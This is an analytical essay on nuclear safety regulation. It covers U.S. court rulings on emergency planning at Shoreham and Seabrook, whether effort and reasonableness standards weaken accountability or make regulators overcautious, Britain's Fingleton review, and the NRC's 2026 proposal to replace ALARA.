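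On 12 February 1985, the D.C. Circuit ruled for a local group called GUARD (Groups United Against Radiation Danger) in its case against the NRC. A licensing board soon attached the opinion to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1985) on a plant in North Carolina. Judge Ginsburg wrote that courts generally respect an agency's interpretation of its own rules, but that an applicant could not sensibly meet a requirement for advance arrangements by making them after an accident. The NRC also assumed that every present and future plant would have adequate hospitals nearby, which in effect meant that every applicant would meet the standard automatically. She thought this assumption was hardly a matter of nuclear expertise.

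The ruling barred the NRC from including a group of people in its standard and then requiring almost nothing for them, but it left the agency considerable freedom. The NRC could examine the hospitals around San Onofre, define what real arrangements would involve, or reconsider whom the rule protected. Ginsburg did not think the rule required anyone to build hospitals or take other extraordinary measures.

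The same issue arose over sirens in the North Carolina order. The owners of the Shearon Harris plant argued that their sirens met federal guidelines. The licensing board replied that guidelines do not have the force of law, and told the owners to address whether the sirens would wake people between 1 and 6 a.m. with their windows closed and air conditioning on. The regulation's objective was to notify nearly everyone in the emergency zone within about 15 minutes. Opponents could use evidence to test whether the sirens would meet that objective, but could not have tested a claim that the owners had made reasonable efforts to warn people. The same board nevertheless dismissed a complaint about the plant's lists of hospitals, and thought that *GUARD* did not appear to affect that decision.

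### When local governments refused to plan

*GUARD* concerned arrangements that plant owners could have made but had not. At Shoreham, on Long Island, New York, the Long Island Lighting Company could not complete the usual emergency plan because the state and Suffolk County would not take part. Massachusetts likewise refused to take part in emergency planning for Seabrook, a plant just across its border in New Hampshire.

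The NRC could still grant a licence after a refusal. In 1980 Congress had allowed it to rely on a utility's plan if no state or local plan met its guidelines, as long as the utility's plan gave reasonable assurance of public safety. The NRC's own rule also let an applicant argue that a defect in its plan was not significant for that plant, that other measures compensated for it, or that there were other compelling reasons to allow operation. The NRC was asked whether the law required it to refuse a licence if it had approved no plan that gave reasonable assurance. It cited its regulations, under which failing the detailed planning standards "may" lead to the refusal of a licence.

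In a 1986 decision on Shoreham, the NRC said it would judge the company's emergency plan on the assumption that local officials, who had rejected it, would do their best to protect the public in a serious accident. It also assumed that they would use the plan, because they would recognise that it was "clearly superior to no plan at all". Lawyers called this the "realism doctrine".

The NRC wrote the doctrine into 10 CFR 50.47(c)(1) in 1987. When it assesses a utility's plan, it recognises as a "reality" that state and local officials "will exercise their best efforts to protect the health and safety of the public". It decides case by case whether this expected response, together with the utility's own measures, is adequate. If the plan's shortcomings result wholly or substantially from governments' refusal to take part, the NRC may presume that officials "would generally follow the utility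 plan". Opponents can rebut the presumption, for example by making a timely, good-faith offer of an adequate public plan that officials would actually use.

An effort standard normally applies to the licensee, but this one concerned people who held no licence, had refused to help and would face no penalty from the NRC if their efforts fell short. The NRC could require the utility to train its own staff, but neither the NRC nor the utility could require a county police force to learn an evacuation route.

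Massachusetts, New York and several other opponents challenged the rule. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it in *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. United States* (1988). The court found it unsurprising that officials who opposed a plant might still follow the only plan available once an accident had begun. It noted that state and local governments preferred planned responses to improvised ones. It also rejected an argument that emergency planning lay outside the NRC's expertise, because Congress had specifically assigned the NRC that task.

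This is in some tension with *GUARD*, where the D.C. Circuit declined to defer to the NRC's assumption about hospitals, but the two courts were considering different rules. In *GUARD* the NRC had interpreted a rule requiring arrangements as requiring almost none. In the Massachusetts case it had amended the rule itself, stated its assumption openly and allowed opponents to rebut it. The First Circuit ruled only on whether the rule was valid in general, and left opponents free to challenge its use at a particular plant. The court relied mainly on the ordinary test of whether an agency acted reasonably and cited *Chevron* only as an alternative, so the end of *Chevron* does little to weaken its reasoning.

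The NRC's assumption was sound as a prediction of what officials would want to do. The opponents did not seriously dispute that state and local governments would try to protect people. Requiring local participation would also have given every county near a reactor a veto over a federal licence, and Congress had allowed for utility plans instead.

But the NRC's own standard is whether protective measures "can and will" be taken, and the assumption covers only "will". Willing officials may still not know which roads the plan closes, how many buses a school needs or who decides when to order an evacuation. Planning and exercises reveal such gaps in time to fix them. A utility can rehearse its own part without the sheriff, but it cannot learn how well the sheriff would perform. The Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the challengers, argued that the rule also assumed that local governments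 had the resources to carry out the plan. The First Circuit replied that it did not. On that reading, the NRC still had to find out whether the resources existed, with little help from the local officials who knew.

Before the best-efforts rule, the NRC had tried to keep emergency exercises out of licensing hearings through a rule that licensing boards need not consider their results. In *Union of Concerned Scientists* (1984), which concerned that earlier rule, the D.C. Circuit held that once the NRC had made an issue material to a licence, it could not deny opponents a hearing on it. The best-efforts rule did not exclude evidence from exercises, but there was less of it where local officials refused to take part.

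Opponents also had difficulty rebutting the presumption. The only method of rebuttal mentioned in the rule was to offer an adequate plan, which a county could not honestly do if it believed no evacuation could succeed. The First Circuit said other methods remained open, but a county would have had to show how its officials would behave in an accident that had never happened. The rule was a defensible way to stop a local boycott from deciding a federal licence, but it was a poor substitute for evidence that an evacuation would work. The NRC should have demanded stronger proof from the utility where local officials had refused to rehearse.

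Seabrook received its full-power licence in 1990 and went into commercial service that year. The D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the licence in January 1991, according to *Litigation Report 1991-02* by the NRC's solicitor (Cordes, 1991). However, according to ELR's *Massachusetts v. NRC* (1991), the court faulted the NRC over the plant's earlier low-power licence for not adequately explaining why it rejected a challenge based on the results of an on-site exercise.

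The NRC granted Shoreham a full-power licence in April 1989, but the company had already agreed with New York State to close the plant, and it never entered commercial service. Its owners had spent billions of dollars on what became the white elephant Douglas had described, though the state, not the NRC, stopped it from running.

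## Whether effort standards weaken accountability

Opponents of a nuclear plant had difficulty rebutting the NRC's best-efforts presumption, and anyone who accuses a licensee of making too little effort can face a similar problem. Critics infer that effort standards weaken accountability, and their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The duty concerns the licensee's conduct, so a bad result does not prove a breach.
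2. The licensee holds most of the evidence about what else it could have done.
3. Courts and inspectors measure its conduct against common practice in the industry.
4. Reviewers defer to whoever made the original technical judgement.
5. A breach is therefore hard to prove, and a licensee that did nothing looks much like one that complied.

### Judging conduct

A duty of reasonable care clearly concerns conduct. The British duty is harder to classify because the House of Lords, in *Chargot*, treated it as a duty to achieve a result.

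A standard that judges conduct can be strict. For example, an inspector can enforce the rule "Test the flood gates every March" by checking when the tests were done. Enforcement is harder when the duty doesn't specify which conduct it requires.

Duties to achieve a result can also leave nobody answerable if it is unclear who must check the result. New Zealand's building rules set out how a building had to perform, but many houses leaked. *Weathertight buildings and performance-based regulation* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimated liability of 11.3 billion New Zealand dollars and notes that earlier reviews blamed the performance-based legislation. It also reports that local authorities applied the rules with little feedback, and that it was unclear who had to identify and analyse failures.

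May (2007), in *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, found that accountability fell short in building, food and nuclear safety where regulators had moved from prescribing actions to regulating systems or results. Critics of effort standards therefore have to show that the alternatives provide more accountability.

### Evidence in the licensee's hands

A licensee nearly always knows more about its plant than anyone else, including what a further precaution would cost. It can exploit this by overstating the cost. At the estuary plant, where a multiplier of ten sets the ceiling at £200 million, the firm could leave the wall as it is if it persuaded the regulator that the extra metre would cost £250 million instead of £30 million. A fixed limit would not solve this problem, because the firm could make the same claim while the regulator was choosing the limit.

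Whether this advantage defeats enforcement depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under Britain's reversed burden, missing evidence counts against the firm. It had the same effect in *The T. J. Hooper*, an American civil case decided on appeal by Judge Learned Hand's federal court (Hand, 1932). In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The shipping contracts excused the barge owners if "reasonable means" had been used to make the barges seaworthy. The owners said they had used due diligence, but the court found that the record did not affirmatively show it. The examinations of the pumps had been perfunctory, and adequate ones would have prevented the loss.

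The barge owners might have won with the same thin record if the cargo owners had been required to prove a lack of diligence. A firm that expects its accuser to have to prove fault has a reason to write little down, unless its licence requires it to record the precautions it considered and why it rejected them. Under such a licence, an inspector can treat a missing record as a breach without working out what the firm should have done.

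### Radios on the tugs

Hand's court also had to decide whether the tugs were at fault for lacking working radio receivers. The crews had brought their own sets, which were out of order, and the tugs' owner neither supplied nor supervised the sets. Whitney's economics course page, *The T.J. Hooper*, reproduces the court's reasoning. Weather reports broadcast from Arlington had predicted increasing winds, and the evening report was worse than the morning one. One northbound tow that received the morning forecast took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, and three others followed. The court concluded that the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* would have sheltered too if they had been properly equipped.

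Only one coastal line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could say it had done what most of the industry did. Hand rejected this defence. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what is required. A suitable radio was cheap, reasonably reliable if maintained, and obviously a great protection.

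The decision shows that custom need not set the standard, but it is weaker evidence that custom won't set it in practice. Hand wrote that some precautions are so imperative that even universal disregard would not excuse their omission. He did not need that principle to decide the case, because some tugs had radios and he could say that their owners "were right, and the others too slack". If no tug had carried one, the cargo owners would have had to persuade a court that the whole industry was wrong, probably with the help of witnesses from that industry. A regulator of a handful of similar plants may face that harder case, and may also have to make it before any accident has shown what the missing precaution would have prevented.

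### Deference to whom

American courts defer to the regulator, not the licensee. A court will probably uphold the NRC's finding that a utility's precautions are inadequate if the NRC explains why. Courts extend the same deference when the NRC accepts the precautions and neighbours challenge that decision. Deference therefore protects a lax licensee only after the regulator has accepted its efforts, and even then judges may refuse to defer, as they did in *GUARD*.

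Inspectors can also defer to a firm's engineers, which is harder for outsiders to detect. If an inspector accepts an engineer's claim that a further precaution is impractical, there may be no written finding for a court to review.

### Deciding before or after the act

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by timing. Officials decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, and what a standard requires afterwards. He treats detail as a separate matter, so a rule can be simple and a standard detailed.

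A rule costs more to write than a standard because the regulator must do the research first, but a standard costs more to use because each firm must predict what an official will decide, and the official must then decide it. Suppose a flood study costs £1 million. If forty plants stand on similar stretches of river, one study can support a rule for all of them, while a standard might lead to forty studies. A general rule saves nothing for a single plant with an unusual site. Kaplow also argues that conduct is more likely to reflect the law when people can cheaply find out what it requires, which favours rules.

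Standards can become more like rules as officials apply them. After the 1932 T.J. Hooper decision, a tug owner without a radio could hardly claim to be unsure whether he needed one. But this happens only if officials publish their decisions and the reasons for them. When an inspector and a firm settle the matter privately, the next firm learns nothing, and outsiders still have no yardstick.

### When a breach is hard to prove

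If a vague duty makes breaches harder to prove, a firm may profit from skipping a safety measure. Suppose skipping the measure saves $20 million, inspectors find the gap half the time, and the penalty for a proven breach is $50 million. If the duty is clear enough for the regulator to prove 90% of the breaches it finds, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.9 × $50 million, or $22.5 million, and the firm does better to comply. If vagueness lowers the chance of proof to 30%, the expected penalty falls to $7.5 million, and the firm can expect to gain $12.5 million by skipping the measure.

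| Chance of proving a breach, once found | Expected penalty | Penalty at which the firm breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $22.5 million | $44 million |
| 80% | $20 million | $50 million |
| 30% | $7.5 million | $133 million |

If inspectors found 30% of gaps, the penalty would have to exceed about $133 million to restore the incentive. More inspections would not be enough, because the expected penalty would be only $15 million even if inspectors found every gap.

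These percentages are assumptions, and the model omits several things that matter to a real firm. If the regulator orders the firm to install the measure as well as pay the penalty, the firm loses its saving whenever it loses the case, and the break-even penalty falls from $133 million to $113 million. A proven breach may also bring bad publicity, and if that cost the firm more than $83 million in lost business, it would fill the gap between $50 million and $133 million.

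A firm bears its accident losses whether or not anyone proves a breach. If the measure would prevent a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that costs the firm $1.5 billion, skipping it adds an expected loss of $15 million. With the $7.5 million expected penalty included, complying is cheaper than skipping the measure. But if the firm has only $1 billion to lose before it goes bankrupt, the expected accident loss falls to $10 million and skipping the measure is cheaper again.

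The calculation also assumes that a compliant firm is never punished. Suppose inspectors question compliant firms as often as non-compliant ones and wrongly establish a breach in 10% of those cases. Complying then reduces the chance of punishment only from 15% to 5%, and the break-even penalty rises to $200 million.

Multiplying the chance of detection by the chance of proof treats the two as interchangeable. Feldman and Teichman (2009), in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, tested this by giving several hundred students in Israel and the United States versions of a hypothetical scenario with the same expected sanction. Participants were less likely to comply when the uncertainty came from imprecise law than when it came from imperfect enforcement of clear law. This suggests that vagueness may reduce compliance more than the calculation implies, although students' answers to a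 hypothetical question are a weak guide to how a utility with a legal department would behave.

### Too little care, or too much

Most firms can choose how much care to take, and more care usually lowers their chance of punishment. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, showed that an uncertain standard can therefore lead firms to take too little care or too much. They returned to the subject in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

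In their model, a firm chooses a level of risk *x*. It gains *B*(*x*) from running that risk and imposes expected losses *L*(*x*) on others. It does not know how strict the court will be, so it faces a probability *F*(*x*) of having to pay for those losses. Its expected gain is *B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*(*x*). At the level of risk that is best for society, *x*\*, a slight increase in risk changes the firm's expected gain at the rate

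[1 − *F*(*x*\*)] *L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*) *L*(*x*\*).

The first part is the extra harm the firm expects not to pay for, which encourages it to take more risk. The second is the cost of a higher chance of being held liable at all, which encourages caution. The firm takes too much risk if the whole expression is positive and too little if it is negative.

Moderate vagueness about the legal standard can make a firm more careful than it should be, while a range that includes very lenient standards makes it careless. Suppose the best level of risk is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flood, expected losses are proportional to that chance, and a firm is liable if its risk exceeds a line drawn by the court. If the line is equally likely to fall anywhere from zero to 10 in 10,000, the firm has only a 10% chance of liability at the best level. Taking a little more risk raises that chance slowly, so the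 firm takes too much. If the line will fall between 0.5 and 1.5 in 10,000, the chance of liability rises steeply with any extra risk, so the firm takes too little risk.

Calfee and Craswell found that firms are most likely to take too little care when the best level of care reduces the risk of an accident almost to zero. This gives critics some support in fields such as nuclear power, but only if courts or regulators might accept much higher risks. Risk aversion, which the basic model excludes, pushes firms back towards caution.

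The penalty calculation also changes when firms can take partial care. Suppose inspectors examine half of all firms, $20 million is the right amount to spend, and the chance of a proven breach falls as spending rises. The last three columns give the firm's spending plus its expected penalty, in millions of dollars.

| Spending on care | Chance of a proven breach, if examined | Cost with a $50 million penalty | Cost with a $70 million penalty | Cost with a $100 million penalty |
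|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 90% | 22.5 | 31.5 | 45 |
| $10 million | 60% | 25 | 31 | 40 |
| $20 million | 30% | 27.5 | 30.5 | 35 |
| $30 million | 5% | 31.25 | 31.75 | 32.5 |

A $50 million penalty leads the firm to spend nothing, $70 million leads it to spend the right amount, and $100 million leads it to spend $10 million too much. The right penalty depends on how far each extra million spent on care lowers the chance of punishment. Calfee and Craswell show that, for a fixed fine, dividing the harm by the probability of punishment gives the right penalty only when the firm has two options. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, likewise found that this division generally fails to give the best deterrence under two of the regimes he compared. The $133 million figure therefore applies to a firm that must either install the measure or skip it.

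*Probabilistic Compliance* instead proposes raising penalties to make up for uncertain detection but not for uncertain law. In the two-option case, the penalty would be the $20 million saving divided by the 50% chance of detection, or $40 million. A firm facing a 30% chance of proof would still skip the measure, so the regulator would also have to clarify the duty. The article argues that reducing uncertainty tends to increase compliance.

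Firms do not always benefit from vagueness. Baker and Raskolnikov write in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that large companies lobby for clear standards and will accept less favourable rules to get them. Their explanation, summarised on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2017, depends on "targeted" enforcement, where larger departures from the law are more likely to draw action. If a firm builds a 5.5-metre wall when the required height could turn out to be anything from 3 to 8 metres, the wall may be 2.5 metres too low, which would make the firm an obvious target. The firm gains nothing if the wall is 2.5 metres higher than necessary. This reasoning is weaker where the regulator cannot see how far short a firm has fallen, the situation that most worries critics of effort standards.

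### Why regulators use effort standards anyway

An effort standard can cover hazards that nobody has listed. Hand accepted that nobody, however diligent, can find every weak spot in a barge's seams, and said this was why pumps were necessary. A firm may therefore have to prepare for a leak it could not have predicted. But nobody can fairly punish it for missing a danger that no reasonable firm would have considered, so the standard holds it responsible only for looking for dangers and keeping sensible reserves.

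Effort standards also adapt to new technology. A safety code written before cheap radio receivers existed would not have required them, but the general duty to make a tug seaworthy covered them without amendment. The drawback was that the tugs' owner did not learn exactly what the duty required until four years after the barges sank.

A single fixed limit also suits some plants badly, and gives firms no reason to improve once they reach it. Suppose raising a wall from 5 to 6 metres would bring a £20 million benefit at each of two plants, but would cost £5 million at one and £300 million at the other, where the ground is difficult. If the limit requires only 5 metres, the first plant can omit a precaution worth four times its cost, while a 6-metre requirement forces the second to spend fifteen times the benefit. Under the reasonably practicable test with a multiplier of ten, a plant must build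 unless the cost exceeds ten times the benefit, so only the first must do so. The regulator could set a separate limit for each plant, but it would then have to do the research it hoped to leave to the firms.

### When the critics are right

These advantages do not answer the complaint about proof, but they make it unwise to treat every effort standard as a loophole. The critics' argument is convincing when the accuser has to prove the breach, the firm need not record the precautions it rejected, and nobody has published a benchmark other than the industry's usual practice. A firm that never considered a precaution can then claim that the precaution would have been unreasonable, and an outsider has little evidence to contradict it.

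Weak proof leads to unsafe conduct only if the penalty, the firm's own accident losses and the damage to its reputation together cost it less than the precaution. Deference by the courts makes matters worse if the regulator has already accepted too little precaution, but it helps a demanding regulator enforce the standard.

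## Whether reasonableness standards make regulators too cautious

Companies that build nuclear plants often make the opposite complaint, that an inspector can always ask for a little more if the law never states how much safety is enough. In February 2025 Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, announced a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce to speed up nuclear projects, led by John Fingleton, a former chief executive of the Office of Fair Trading. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and said regulation was central to the decline. He argued that the duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable sometimes works as a "ratchet", forcing radiation doses ever lower even when the benefit is negligible.

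### A stopping point that became a target

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which was once part of HSE, gives its inspectors numerical targets based on HSE's three bands of risk. Each target has an upper figure, which marks the edge of the unacceptable band, and a lower figure, below which ONR thinks its inspectors' time is better spent elsewhere. For a member of the public near a plant, the upper figure is the legal limit of 1 millisievert (mSv, a unit of radiation dose) a year, and the lower figure is 0.02 mSv a year.

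The lower figure combines HSE's view that a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death is broadly acceptable with the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, which ONR uses. The model assumes that any dose of radiation carries some risk of cancer and that the risk rises in proportion to the dose. Under this model, the risk of fatal cancer is 5% per sievert (1,000 mSv). Dividing one in a million by 5% gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv.

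The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. In Cornwall, where radon gas is more common, the average is 8.3 mSv, so moving there from an average area adds 5.6 mSv a year, 280 times ONR's lower figure of 0.02 mSv. Fingleton infers from the national average that 0.02 mSv is far too strict. The comparison shows that the risk is small, but on the LNT model a plant's emissions add the same risk whatever the natural background, and the plant's neighbours did not choose to be exposed to them.

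His criticism of how people use the figure is stronger. ONR's policy does not make 0.02 mSv compulsory. A firm may stop above it if going lower is not reasonably practicable, but must go below it if doing so is reasonably practicable. Fingleton reports that firms and inspectors nevertheless treat the figure as a target, so designers now aim for a level that was meant to mark when inspectors should stop asking for more.

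In 2006 the regulator lowered its dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, though it acknowledged that its estimates of the risk had not changed significantly. Firms therefore faced a stricter target because they had reduced doses. This is the best evidence of a ratchet in Fingleton's report, since it rests on the regulator's own explanation. Relevant good practice can tighten in the same way when inspectors treat the newest plant's precautions as the minimum for the next one. In such cases industry practice may be stricter than is reasonable, unlike in *The T. J. Hooper*, where the tug owners took fewer precautions than they should have.

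### What the case studies show

Two of Fingleton's examples come from the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a design that British regulators assessed before anyone applied to build it. Its spent fuel pool sat on the operating deck, as is standard for reactors of this type. Some ONR inspectors objected. They cited a 30-centimetre limit on lifting at Sizewell B, a plant with a fundamentally different design, as good practice. Their alternatives included a ramp that would have needed a 230-metre structure. Fingleton says some of these alternatives would have increased risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the dispute had taken significant time and money.

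In the other case, the designers added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation system. Fingleton writes that this expensive change cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If he means the public limit, each neighbour's dose fell by at most 0.0001 mSv a year, which on the LNT model removes a 1 in 200 million chance of fatal cancer. If 100,000 people received that benefit for 60 years, the filters would save 0.03 lives, worth £60,000 at £2 million a life. Even with a multiplier of ten, the reasonably practicable test would have required the filters only if they cost less than £600,000.

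If the filters cost several million pounds, the law already excused the designers from fitting them, but Fingleton explains why a firm might fit them anyway. Arguing with a regulator can take more effort than adding equipment, and newcomers to Britain worry that resistance will damage their reputation with inspectors. Some firms are close to monopolies and have little financial reason to resist. Regulators are often willing to say that a proposal is "not good enough" without saying what would be. The Atomic Weapons Establishment did push back over earthquake protection for a new building, and saved about £94 million and nine months without any change in the law. A Taskforce member told a UK parliamentary committee in April 2026 that the group had identified a "systems problem", not simply risk-averse regulators.

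Fingleton does not cite the evidence behind his case studies, partly to protect the people who supplied it, so outsiders cannot check whether ONR's inspectors would describe the fuel pool dispute in the same way. Complaints also cannot show how often inspectors ask for too much, or how much of a British reactor's cost is due to their requests. The evidence supports the claim that regulators and firms sometimes spend heavily to remove very small doses, but it does not establish that British nuclear regulation as a whole is too cautious. The industry's good safety record does not establish this either, since major accidents are rare even where precautions are only just adequate.

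### The British reforms

Fingleton wanted ministers, not regulators, to define how much nuclear risk is tolerable. He regards this as a judgement about what society values, and says regulators had to make it because governments had not. Ministers can also weigh benefits that an inspector cannot. By his figures, one reactor at Hinkley Point C, under construction in Somerset, could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. An inspector who delays the reactor to remove a tiny radiation risk cannot take into account the extra emissions or the harm to health from gas pollution.

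He proposed that ministers direct ONR to treat any risk in the lowest band as low enough, unless there were strong and compelling reasons to reduce it further. He also wanted to replace the gross disproportion test with a list of factors for deciding what is proportionate. One factor would be whether a safety measure might prevent "a desirable activity".

The UK government accepted all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations in principle, but it was more cautious than Fingleton about gross disproportion. In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), it promised to define the term in legislation, whereas Fingleton would have dropped it. It planned to consult by summer 2026, settle the changes by the end of the year and maintain the existing level of protection. An independent expert panel would define "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "intolerable" for the nuclear industry by June, but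 would not revise the LNT model, the legal dose limits or HSE's framework.

Ministers said that the 0.02 mSv target leads regulators to impose upgrades with "no health benefits". That is hard to reconcile with keeping the LNT model, under which every reduction in dose brings some benefit. A more defensible claim would have been that the benefits are too small to justify the cost.

They also promised to change ONR's legal purposes, but described the change in two ways. In the summary, ONR receives a statutory objective to further the government's growth, climate and national security goals. A later passage says only that ONR will be able to consider these factors. A regulator that may consider growth can decide that it should not affect a particular safety decision, while one with an objective to further growth may have to justify any decision that holds it back.

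Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported on 30 September that the Centre for British Progress had found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late.

ONR had meanwhile begun revising the guidance that was supposed to follow from them. According to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), it consulted on its Safety Assessment Principles, which contain the numerical targets, from 27 July to 18 September and planned to publish the final version in December 2026. Respondents therefore had to comment before they knew how the panel would define a broadly acceptable risk.

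ONR also published a policy on relevant good practice. Wangmo reports that the policy describes good practice as a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe, and lists sources inspectors may consider. In September ONR told the Chancellor that it had issued new guidance to help firms write clearer and more proportionate safety cases, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). These changes may help a firm willing to argue with its inspector, but they do not specify how much risk is low enough.

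### The American proposal to drop ALARA

For about 50 years, the NRC has required its licensees to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limits. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, directed the agency to reconsider this rule and its reliance on the LNT model, and to consider "determinate radiation limits".

The NRC published its proposal on 15 July 2026. According to the legal summary in Mondaq (2026), the agency kept the LNT model because the scientific evidence did not support a dose below which radiation is safe. It also kept its ordinary dose limits of 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem for the public. One rem is 10 mSv, so the public limit is the same as Britain's and the limit for workers is two and a half times Britain's.

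The NRC would remove ALARA altogether. It considered clarifying that the rule requires only reasonable measures, but thought this would not end the disputes. A "graded approach" would replace ALARA, requiring licensees to take more precautions as doses pass fixed thresholds, to give reasonable assurance that nobody exceeds the limit.

| Yearly dose | What the licensee does |
|---|---|
| Worker, above 0.1 rem | Trains and instructs the worker |
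| Worker, above 0.5 rem | Monitors the worker's individual dose |
| Worker, above 5 rem | Uses a special procedure for exceeding the ordinary limit |
| Member of the public, below 0.025 rem | Need not analyse the dose |
| Member of the public, 0.025 rem or more | Can use a cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to add protection |

Because the training and monitoring requirements already exist, the main change for workers is that a licensee who can reliably keep their exposure under the limit no longer has a general duty to reduce it further.

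The effect on the public is easier to calculate. The NRC's guidance gives $5,200, in 2014 dollars, as an example of a reasonable amount to spend to avoid one person-rem (a dose of one rem to one person). Suppose a plant gives each of 1,000 neighbours 0.02 rem a year, or 20 person-rem in total. At that rate, avoiding the dose would be worth $104,000 a year. A filter that removed it for $50,000 a year would be worth about twice its cost, so ALARA would give the NRC a good reason to require it. Under the proposal, the licensee would not even have to analyse the dose, although on the LNT model it would cause about one death a century.

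Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the change by describing a road with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour and a second rule that drivers must go as slowly as reasonably achievable. He argued that reactor designers face the same uncertainty as a driver who can't tell whether that means 50, 45 or 25.

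Traffic law has something like the second rule. Many American states require drivers to go no faster than is reasonable for the conditions, even if that is below the posted limit, because 55 mph may be too fast in fog. But that rule mainly matters in bad conditions, while ALARA applies all the time. A driver can also slow down at once, while a designer may have to guess years in advance what an inspector will accept. Nieh's comparison is a good argument for publishing figures such as the $5,200, but a weaker one for ignoring doses that licensees could cheaply avoid.

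Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objects that without ALARA, companies would lose an incentive to maintain the practices that protect workers and the public. He concedes that ALARA may be imperfect but credits it with reducing exposure to very low levels, and he points out that low doses are harmful according to the NRC's own models. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, supports dropping ALARA because people disagree about what is reasonable, and she would prefer a number.

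Both are probably right. Numbers would make the duty easier to predict, and removing the duty to reduce doses below those numbers would weaken protection. The NRC could have kept a cost-benefit duty at every dose and published the figures for it. The rule would have been less simple, since licensees would still have to examine small doses, but the NRC could have told them exactly when to stop reducing doses.

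The proposal also loosens some limits. A worker could receive up to 10 rem in one year if the total over five years stayed within 25 rem. Caffrey says 10 rem is close to a level known to raise the risk of cancer, though she would accept it occasionally. Licensees could apply case by case for higher limits on public exposure. Comments on the proposal closed on 31 August 2026, and Texas Public Radio reported the rule could take effect early in 2027.

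Opponents might struggle to overturn the removal of ALARA in court. The NRC considers its existing dose limits sufficient for adequate protection. If a court agrees, requiring lower doses would go beyond adequate protection, and under the 1987 ruling on backfitting the agency may order such improvements but does not have to.

### Clarity, leniency and political control

Clarifying a standard, lowering it and putting the regulator under political direction are different changes, though reformers often describe them all as making regulation proportionate. At the estuary plant, where another metre of wall would cost £30 million and bring a benefit of £20 million, HSE's rules of thumb could put the firm's spending ceiling anywhere from £40 million to £200 million. If Parliament fixed the multiplier at three, the firm would know that its ceiling was £60 million and would still have to build the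 extra metre. If Parliament fixed it at one, the duty would be just as clear, but the ceiling would fall to £20 million and the firm could leave the metre out. If ministers instead told the regulator to give weight to the country's need for electricity, the decision might depend on how much they wanted the plant that year.

The promised British definition of gross disproportion could therefore clarify the duty, lower it or do both. Fingleton's proposal for the lowest band would clarify and lower the duty, because the duty to reduce risk now continues there. Removing ALARA would also do both. A lower standard may still be the right choice if it frees money for measures that save more lives, but ministers should then defend it as a lower standard and explain why the risk is worth accepting.

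Political direction raises a separate concern. ONR's new objective resembles the position of the AEC, which had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) argues that treating caution as inefficiency may shift the baseline for judging what is proportionate. It also questions how far ministers can lawfully steer a regulator whose statutory role requires it to decide independently.

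British ministers have tried to influence how regulators work without directing individual decisions. In a passage quoted in Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review Comment*, Starmer asked regulators to be "active enablers of progress" while keeping those decisions independent. The Chancellor told regulators and industry in a government letter of March 2026 that delay "is not a neutral outcome". Fingleton insisted that nobody outside ONR should intervene in its safety decisions.

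That separation is sound in principle but difficult to maintain. Lord Vallance, a minister in the energy department, chairs a panel that oversees the reforms, and ONR's chief executive is a core member, according to ONR's *experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026). The panel meets quarterly and reports directly to the prime minister's office. Its terms of reference, published by ONR, make its oversight advisory, so it cannot order ONR to accept a reactor. But ONR's chief executive must regularly discuss the pace of reform with a minister whose department promotes nuclear power, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether those discussions affect what inspectors will accept.

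The American direction is more forceful. Trump's order addressed a particular safety rule, and Nieh presented the rule's removal as part of an overhaul the order required. He justified the overhaul by citing urgent demand for electricity, partly from AI data centres. The NRC still rejected a safe threshold for radiation, which shows that it kept some scientific independence, although the order had told it only to consider such limits.

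In the same year the NRC also brought forward its mandatory hearings, sped up contested ones and narrowed the work of its advisory committee. A shorter schedule need not make a plant less safe. But an outsider might discover through the hearings or the committee that political pressure had influenced a technical judgement, so cutting them back while the White House is pressing for faster approvals makes such influence harder to detect.

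### Whether both complaints have one cause

A vague standard can make regulators too cautious about a plant before construction and too lenient once its owners have spent billions, because whoever applies the standard decides what it means. A company that needs approval before it can build is in a weak position, since delay costs it money and the inspector loses nothing by asking for another study. If the plant is already running and a critic has to prove that it is unsafe, the firm can keep operating during the dispute, so its view of what is reasonable tends to prevail.

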